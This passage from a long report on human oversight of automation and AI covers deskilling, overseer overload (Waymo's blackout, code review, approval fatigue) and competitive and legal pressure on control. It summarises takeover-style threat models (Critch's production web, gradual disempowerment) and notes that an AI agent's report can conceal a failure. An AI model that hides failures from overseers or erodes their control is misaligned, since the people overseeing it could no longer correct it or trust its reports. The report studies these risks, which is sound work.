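| Poland, experienced | Adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest loss of skill. At one end of the confidence interval, their odds of finding a polyp would have fallen by about a quarter. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, lies outside that interval, although the two measures aren't quite the same. The figures for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

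Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm might disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This explanation is plausible, but it fits less well with a Japanese study. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 examinations at a centre that put AI in half of its rooms for three years, so examinations with and without AI went on side by side, as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study doesn't rule out a loss.

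The Polish effect, if it is real, may be closer to a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after three months of part-time help from AI. Budzyń's team suspects that they became less motivated and less focused without it. This is no better for patients, but the doctors may need a reason to search carefully again rather than retraining.

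### People who never learn the skill

Someone who learns a job alongside a machine has no older skill to fall back on. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Chance decided who got the AI, which avoids the main weakness of the Polish comparison. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises using Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

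The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because a person who supervises an AI programmer has to find errors. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

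The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second exercise, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. A manager who looked only at finished work would have preferred the AI group, even though it had learned less.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four people handed over all the coding, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Another seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more curious or more able. Still, the comparison suggests that a company can both use AI and train people if it takes care over how they use it.

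The experiment lasted about an hour and tested knowledge of one package straight afterwards. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens to a beginner over several years. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which require even less thought from the user, but they tested only a chat assistant. In their first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. An employer who asks trainees to work unaided some of the time may have the same problem.

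*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments. AI help repeatedly improved performance on the task at hand, while later unassisted performance stayed flat or fell, depending on how people interacted with the AI. The paper adds that current data on AI adoption mostly cover how people use skills they already have. Such data could look excellent for years even if few newcomers were learning to do the work.

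In many occupations, the worry about trainees is still an inference rather than something shown by direct evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession.

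### When an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose a skill without noticing, because the work still gets done as long as the machine runs. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they no longer understood the task well enough to do it properly, although they were still responsible for the results.

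The researchers trace this to a loop. Relying on the software made staff and managers complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own knowledge and to checking the output. As their knowledge declined, they had to rely on the software even more. This could continue without staff or managers noticing. A case study of one firm can show how such a loss happens, but not how often.

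Staff turnover can have the same result even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a plant stops running a process by hand when it installs an AI controller, and a tenth of its operators leave and are replaced each year. After seven years, fewer than half of the operators would have run the process by hand, and after twenty years, about one in eight. The decline could be faster in practice, because the people with the most manual experience are often the closest to retirement. At Yokkaichi, veteran operators judged whether the controller's instructions made sense before it took over the valves. If the company wants to replace the controller in 2040, it may have few people left who can judge the new one's instructions.

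### How much does the loss matter?

It often makes sense to let a skill go. Few drivers can start a car with a hand crank, and nobody is less safe as a result. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. When a tool reliably does part of the job, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors would need if the AI were missing or misleading.

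One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre imagined a defender of AI asking who cares about lost skill if doctors identify more cancer. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the person and the machine together do better than the person used to do alone. It would have been premature in Poland, where doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was more than they found without AI in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they found before it arrived. The difference from the earlier figure was not statistically significant, and changes in patients and workload could explain it. But a hospital that compared only examinations with and without AI during those months would have seen a clear improvement, and might have wrongly concluded that its doctors were finding more adenomas than before.

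Bainbridge's advice on shutdowns implies that whether industrial operators can do without a skill depends largely on whether the process can stop safely. Operators who can shut a plant down and wait for a specialist may not need to know how to run it by hand, but pilots over the Atlantic need to be able to fly manually. Both still need enough understanding to recognise a bad decision, unless an independent safety layer will catch it. A plant could reasonably stop requiring manual skills but still require that understanding, which is easier to maintain than every operator's readiness to take over. Simulators can preserve some of both, and Casner's results suggest using them mainly to practise diagnosis and planning.

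People also gain new skills as supervisors. They learn how an automated controller usually behaves, when it performs poorly, and which of its alarms to take seriously. This knowledge is valuable, but it comes mostly from normal operation and may not help much with a failure that hasn't happened before.

Nobody knows how long operators who supervise AI for a whole career keep the skills they need to take over. No study has followed such operators for decades, and learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi haven't been running long enough for one. The research above covers pilots, doctors, programmers and accountants, not control-room crews. A company about to hand a process over to AI could begin to fill the gap by testing its operators on simulated faults every year, ideally alongside a similar crew that still works by hand. The first test has to come before the handover, because the company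 can't reconstruct that baseline later.

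## Can a limited number of people keep up with many fast machines?

Even an alert and skilled operator can deal with only one problem at a time. A small staff can still oversee thousands of machines if the machines seldom need help and don't all need it at once. That condition can fail within minutes. Hiring more people sometimes solves this, but some machines do damage before anyone could respond.

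### How many machines can one person serve?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can serve her fan-out. It depends on how long a machine runs before it needs attention (its neglect time, NT) and how long each intervention takes (the interaction time, IT):

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs a minute of help, its operator can help nine other robots before the first one needs her again, so her fan-out is 10.

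The formula assumes that the robots take turns. Real requests arrive at random, and companies usually have a pool of people answering them, so a more practical measure is the share of the time these people are busy:

workload ratio = (machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request) / staff

A hypothetical company has 1,000 driverless vehicles and 12 people who handle requests for help. Each vehicle needs help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. The 500 requests an hour take 500 minutes, or 8.33 hours, of work. The ratio of work to staff is 8.33 / 12 = 0.69, so staff are busy 69% of the time.

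Waiting times rise steeply as the ratio approaches 1, so a manager who adds vehicles to use the apparent slack could make waits much longer. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (requests arrive at random and some take longer than others), the average wait is about 3 seconds when staff are 69% busy and about 80 seconds when they are 95% busy. Requests need to rise by only 37% to cause that increase.

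Suppose that requests rise fivefold. Then 2,500 arrive each hour, but the staff can handle only 720, so the backlog starts growing by 1,780 an hour. That growth soon slows because the company has only 1,000 vehicles, and a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Each vehicle now needs help after 24 minutes of driving, so fan-out has dropped from 121 to 25, and 12 people can keep only 300 vehicles going. If vehicles stop while they wait, about 700 will eventually be standing still, each waiting nearly an hour for a one-minute answer.

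The harm depends on where the vehicles stop. Seven hundred of them could block a city if they stopped in the middle of intersections, but would be a nuisance if they parked at the kerb. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually manage the driving. But the confirmation requests came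 faster than the agents could answer.

Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a timeline. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their normal level and replies slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops.

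The rest needed someone to come and move the car, which happened at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. The company's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

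A shortage of agents may not have been the only cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car at the back of such a jam doesn't help until the one in front has moved. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than the shortage. Waymo has since told the city that it created a kind of triage system, which fits his suggestion but doesn't confirm it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

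Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request human confirmation less often, largely because it had too many cars for people to check. It can now mark a region as having a power outage, which gives cars there enough context to cross dark intersections "more decisively", and an internal alert warns staff when requests surge. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to its current scale.

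This may well be the right decision. If agents nearly always told the car to go ahead, the check added little but delay. Agents also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. But Waymo has declined to publish how often an agent's answer changes what a car does, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up.

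### What more staff can fix

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, 70 agents could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car with the whole fleet on the road.

Nobody outside the company can tell how close it normally comes to that limit. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo told the senator only that agents answer in seconds on average, that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent replies, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. These all reduce the agents' workload, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how often the cars ask for help.

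Adding staff works well when machines need help for unrelated reasons. In a large fleet, such requests tend to average out, and agents who serve several cities can help wherever it is busy. The blackout was different because one event made many cars send the same request at the same time. It resembled a common-cause failure, except that it overwhelmed the people instead of the equipment.

Staffing for such an event is expensive. The invented company would need 42 people to keep pace with the surge and 60 to bring the workload back to 69%. On an ordinary day, those 60 people would be busy only 14% of the time and would probably get bored, like the supervisors in the vigilance experiments. The company could keep extra people on call instead, but they would have to start quickly. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

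Reducing the number of machines may be cheaper. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer vehicles available if necessary. At five times the normal request rate, the invented company's 12 people could look after 200 vehicles at their usual workload, so the other 800 would have to leave the road. The company would lose revenue but preserve oversight. This only works if the vehicles can park without help and the company acts before the queue builds up.

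### Too much code to review

Overload is harder to see when people review software than when they supervise cars. A stalled car gets attention because it blocks the street, but unreviewed software sits in a queue, and a busy reviewer can clear it in seconds by approving it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. It analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

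The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automated AI review went from about 19% of changes to 84%. Applying the human percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
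| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. A company that measured only its reviewers' work would have missed this increase.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. The share of changes that programmers later reversed fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss security holes that nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Much of the old review may also have caught very little, in which case the company lost less than the table suggests. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see a smaller increase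 in code.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) raise the same concern about AI development in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that AI could produce more work than people can oversee long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less care, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change, but the trend is consistent with what He and colleagues found inside a company.

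### What sampling and prioritising can fix

Code reviewers already ration their attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 36% of developers said they judge a change's risk or importance before deciding how closely to review it, and 40% sort their queues by factors such as risk and deadlines. Some push work back to the sender. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written changes, found that 51% of respondents put off very large changes that the sender had not split up, and the same share put off changes to the program's behavior that came without tests. About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

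Prioritising is sensible if people can tell in advance which changes are dangerous, but they often can't, because a serious fault may be in a change that looks routine. One safeguard is to check some changes at random, including the routine ones.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of this for AI companies. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, rather like a thesis defence. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. The audit would test whether anyone understands the work, which a record of approvals doesn't show.

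Random checks are much better at finding widespread problems than a single disastrous change. Suppose auditors examine 5% of all changes and always recognise a bad one. If 60 changes are bad, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only one change is bad, the chance is 5%. A company can therefore use sampling to learn that its reviewers have stopped paying attention, but it will probably miss the one change that brings down the system. It would still have to check every change that could do that much harm.

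### Approving without looking

AI agents may also overload a single user by asking for permission dozens of times in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them.

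Anthropic has also tested how often people stop dangerous commands. Hyrax, a website that reported on the test, says that participants caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain such a low early rate. Many participants may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells the agent and was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which reportedly caught 89% of the same commands.

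More staff wouldn't help much here, because a second person who clicks through fifty requests will get tired too. Asking fewer and better questions might help. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users probably wanted something different, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that people read a plan before answering. Too many requests can also leave a company with no human check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who get tired of the requests can turn them all off with a single setting, which it calls unsafe in most situations.

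### Too fast for anyone

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. Its software was conventional automation, not AI. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US financial regulator, reports that a technician missed one server when Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. The new code reused a signal that still activated an abandoned function on that server. The function no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading.

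The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second. Even a hundred people couldn't have approved them one by one.

Senior employees at Knight saw unusual positions piling up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen sent no alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

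An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone diagnosing the fault. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold, so they grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working cut-off at $2 million could have stopped the trading in about a second. Under Bainbridge's rule, failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, whether the controller is an old trading program or a new AI agent.

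However, the safety of an automatic stop depends on the state it leaves the machine in. A trading system that stops sending orders mostly loses business, but the Waymo cars caused trouble by stopping. Engineers have to work out a safe state for each machine in advance, which may be difficult for a car in traffic.

Groups of AI agents could combine Knight's speed with the volume problem in software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such groups. An agent that hands work to ten others can create a backlog for its supervisor before she has read the first result. Limiting how many actions the group may take before a review would slow it to a pace she can follow, but the company would lose some of the speed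 it bought the agents for.

People can still prevent very fast failures if they act beforehand. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server at Knight. The firm had another chance that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails, starting at about 8:01, that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

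## Do competition and law weaken or protect human control?

Competition mostly weakens human control, and law protects it best when a company has to prove that a change is safe before making it. A supervisor costs money every day but prevents an accident only occasionally, so a company under competitive pressure always has a reason to cut the job. Some writers expect this pressure to push people out of whole industries, even if every AI system works as intended. Others think lawsuits, regulators and public opposition would interrupt the process long before that.

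### Do firms that cut oversight win?

The basic argument is that competition weakens human control because oversight takes time and money. A firm that cuts oversight can sell more cheaply or deliver faster, so it takes business from its rivals and grows. The rivals then have to cut their own oversight or shrink. This can happen even if nobody wants less oversight and no machine malfunctions.

The effect of competition on human control depends largely on whether oversight slows a firm's growth or only reduces its profit. If two firms start at equal size and only one keeps human reviewers, the reviewers might cost that firm 2% of its revenue without slowing its growth. It would then still have half of the two firms' combined business after 20 years. If the reviewers slow its growth from 10% a year to 8%, its share falls to 41% over the same period. If AI lets the rival grow by 50% a year while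 reviewers hold the other firm to 30%, its share falls to about 5%. The argument that competition weakens human control is therefore fairly weak for a chemical plant, where equipment limits output, and stronger for software or trading, where people are often the slowest part of the process.

Companies cut oversight as they expand or try to save money. Uber halved its test crews, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew. But neither case shows that cutting oversight helped the company beat its rivals. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash in Tempe, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving division to Aurora.

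### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies the argument to the whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Humanity dies out in his stories, but no single person or AI system is the cause.

In one version, companies first buy AI assistants for their managers. The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they do better than the rest. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with one another. Once automated manufacturers can build almost anything these firms need, the manufacturers and firms form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend too heavily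 on the companies' facilities to shut them down. The machines then gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch also explains why the boards would give up control. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that they all keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does, and antitrust law may hinder an agreement.

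Critics replied that the AI systems in this story must be misaligned, meaning their aims differ from those of the people they work for. An AI system that served its shareholders well would not maximise production for its own sake. If drinking water were running out, it would try to secure some for them. The critics also argued that a company could look after people's interests while losing very little efficiency, so competition wouldn't force it to stop.

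Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. For instance, if an AI system makes a million decisions and has a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.9999^1,000,000, which is practically zero. But the system would make only about 100 bad decisions, and a company can survive those if somebody notices and reverses them. They become a serious threat if some are irreversible, or if they all push in the same direction.

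His other answer is more persuasive. He accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks that firms that ignored human interests could gain an early lead and keep it. A story can't settle this disagreement, because it is about growth rates, as in the example of the two firms.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from companies to culture and government. Its first premise is that these institutions serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. A state that needs its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, even if its leaders care little about them.

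The second premise is that AI could do this work better or more cheaply, so institutions would no longer depend on people to do it. People could then influence institutions only through votes and purchases. The third is that losing influence in one area would weaken it in others. A company that grew rich through automation could lobby for weaker rules, which would let it automate more. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even without a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI system seizing power.

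The same reasoning applies inside a factory. When operators refuse an unsafe order, their manager has to take the refusal seriously if the plant can't run without them. They can still object if the plant runs just as well without them, but the manager can ignore the objection much more easily.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson's rough notes on the paper, argues that the conclusion goes too far. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, but sees no convincing reason why owners and political leaders would lose it too. He guesses that everyone losing power, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

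Kulveit replies that formal power can stop bringing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. Someone else objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. One was executed and another deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. The history therefore supports Kulveit's claim that a title can lose its power, but not the idea that its holder would fail to notice. Shareholders may be in a weaker position than the kings were, because they could own an entire company and still be unable to tell whether its automated management was acting in their interests.

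Davidson also expects the people in charge to coordinate, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that two firms earn 10 each per year if both keep their human checks, and 7 each if both drop them. A firm that drops them alone earns 15 for one year, then 7 a year once its rival drops them too. It gains 5 once and loses 3 in every later year. Keeping the checks is therefore the better choice for any firm that values next year's profit at more than 62.5% of this year's, as most firms probably do.

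The agreement breaks down if a firm can gain a permanent lead in that first year, or if its rival can't see that it has dropped the checks. Kulveit's side adds that the firms might not agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating. Leaders might also knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich for life and leaves AI in charge afterwards. Such an agreement might work for a few AI companies, but it is much less likely to work for thousands of trucking firms, which would need a regulator to set a common rule.

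Finally, Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is a good reason not to assume the worst, but the time helps only if people notice the problem and can still do the work. The accountants who relied on their software for years noticed what they had lost only when the firm stopped using it.

### Liability, insurance and customers

Arguments of this kind often leave out the people who would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects the path to branch or reverse because people interpret what a new technology is doing to them, form coalitions and make political demands. The criticism is fair, but his mostly historical and sociological evidence shows only that opposition is likely, not that it would win. He also warns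 that opposition could bring major social conflict.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep oversight. A company that thinks only about money will pay for supervision when

λ × Δp × H > s

where λ is the share of the harm that the company has to pay for, Δp is how much supervision lowers the yearly chance of an accident, H is the harm an accident would do, and s is the yearly cost of supervision. For example, suppose supervision costs $200,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. It then prevents $300,000 of expected harm a year. A company that would have to pay for all of the harm keeps its supervisors, but one that would pay for only half saves money by dismissing them. A small company with $20 million in assets has even less reason to keep them, because it can't lose more than it owns.

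The formula also assumes that managers know the risk. Knight Capital bore its own trading loss, so it had a strong financial reason to install a working cut-off, but it had not.

Insurance can help with this, because a manager who ignores a 0.3% chance of disaster may pay attention to a higher premium. An insurer can also refuse to cover a plant that lacks certain safeguards. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for a new kind of AI controller. If the premium doesn't depend on the safeguards, insurance may make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for the accident.

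Neither liability nor insurance protects human control for its own sake. If insurers found that plants with nobody in the control room had fewer accidents, lower premiums for those plants would encourage companies to remove people.

Customers probably put less pressure on most of industry to keep people in control. Airline passengers may care how many pilots are flying, but a tyre maker buying synthetic rubber can't easily tell whether a person or an automated controller set the valves. But companies have their own reasons for caution. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion because circumstances change in ways nobody can specify in advance. He still expects owners to split off routine operations into separate automated businesses, and thinks machines could eventually monitor those too.

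### Why airliners still need two pilots

Aviation regulators can block a change before it takes effect. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights would need fewer pilots. They argue that existing automation, with better systems and new procedures, could make this safe.

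EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned a study of whether the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently show that it would be. They examined each of the crew's tasks and drew on earlier studies, industry interviews, a large survey and two experiments in realistic airliner simulators.

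One problem was that the pilot at the controls could fall ill. In an earlier simulation, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Sensors that track a pilot's eyes, heart or brain activity were less accurate than a colleague, who can see someone sweating or ask if he is all right. Software that looks for illogical commands isn't much help during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

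Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In one experiment, most participants found it hard, while something was going wrong, to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period. A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their work. In one simulated failure, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Toilet breaks were also a difficulty, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and the planned periods alone at the controls lasted up to two and a half hours.

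The study required proof that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, and it did not establish that flying with one is more dangerous. The manufacturers gave no details of some of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't estimate how much those would help, and the two-pilot rule stayed in place. The result was a research finding, not a ruling on an application. EASA now plans to focus on testing new cockpit technology with two pilots on duty, and has not ruled out reconsidering later.

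The competitive pressure may have been modest, so this may not show that regulation overcame strong competition. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, while the new systems and training would cost money.

The proposal also faced organised opposition of the kind Jedlička describes. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argued in a paper for the United Nations aviation agency that automation should support two pilots and can't make up for the loss of one. IFALPA has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but its main concerns match the study's. It goes further than the study in doubting that the risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level.

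Few industries work this way. The software company that reviewed a smaller share of its code didn't have to prove to a regulator that the change was safe.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act applies a more general rule to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose as reducing the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

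The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. A company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

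Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an operator who watches a controller and can stop it may satisfy the rule. The article also applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water, but probably not a system that only schedules repairs at a factory.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, employment and credit assessment. Garrigues, a law firm, gives 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products. The situation is more complicated for factories because the amendment treats machinery as a special case,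 according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

### Can people do what the law asks?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like this often require something people can't do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies required of overseers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies describe. The policies can then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and for its vendor to avoid responsibility.

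Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rules for AI agents. Governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do, but say little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision. The evidence from industry gives reasons to take this seriously:

| What an overseer must be able to do | What can prevent it |
|---|---|
| Notice anomalies | People often miss faults that seldom occur |
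| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not help, since training doesn't reliably prevent the bias |
| Interpret the output | An AI agent's report can conceal a failure |
| Override or reverse a decision | Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second |
| Stop the system safely | Waymo cars that stopped at intersections blocked traffic |

Green's argument is strongest against a rule that merely requires a person to be present. Article 14 is better because it makes developers responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. A developer whose system acts too fast for anyone to follow can't meet the requirement just by putting an employee in front of a screen. But the wording could be read weakly, so that a company complies by showing that it has a stop button and a training course, without ever testing whether anyone uses the button in time.

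Green studied government algorithms rather than industrial ones, and many of these help officials make decisions about individual people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. An operator at a chemical plant can often see the result of a bad decision on her instruments within minutes, and an independent safety layer may protect her if she misses it. Engineers can also look for patterns over weeks, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. This oversight can't stop a single bad action, but it can lead the company to redesign or retrain the system before the next one.

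Green would require government agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review before using the algorithm. The study of single-pilot flying followed much the same logic. Regulators could apply this logic to Article 14 by asking for the results of tests with planted faults.

### Who gets the blame?

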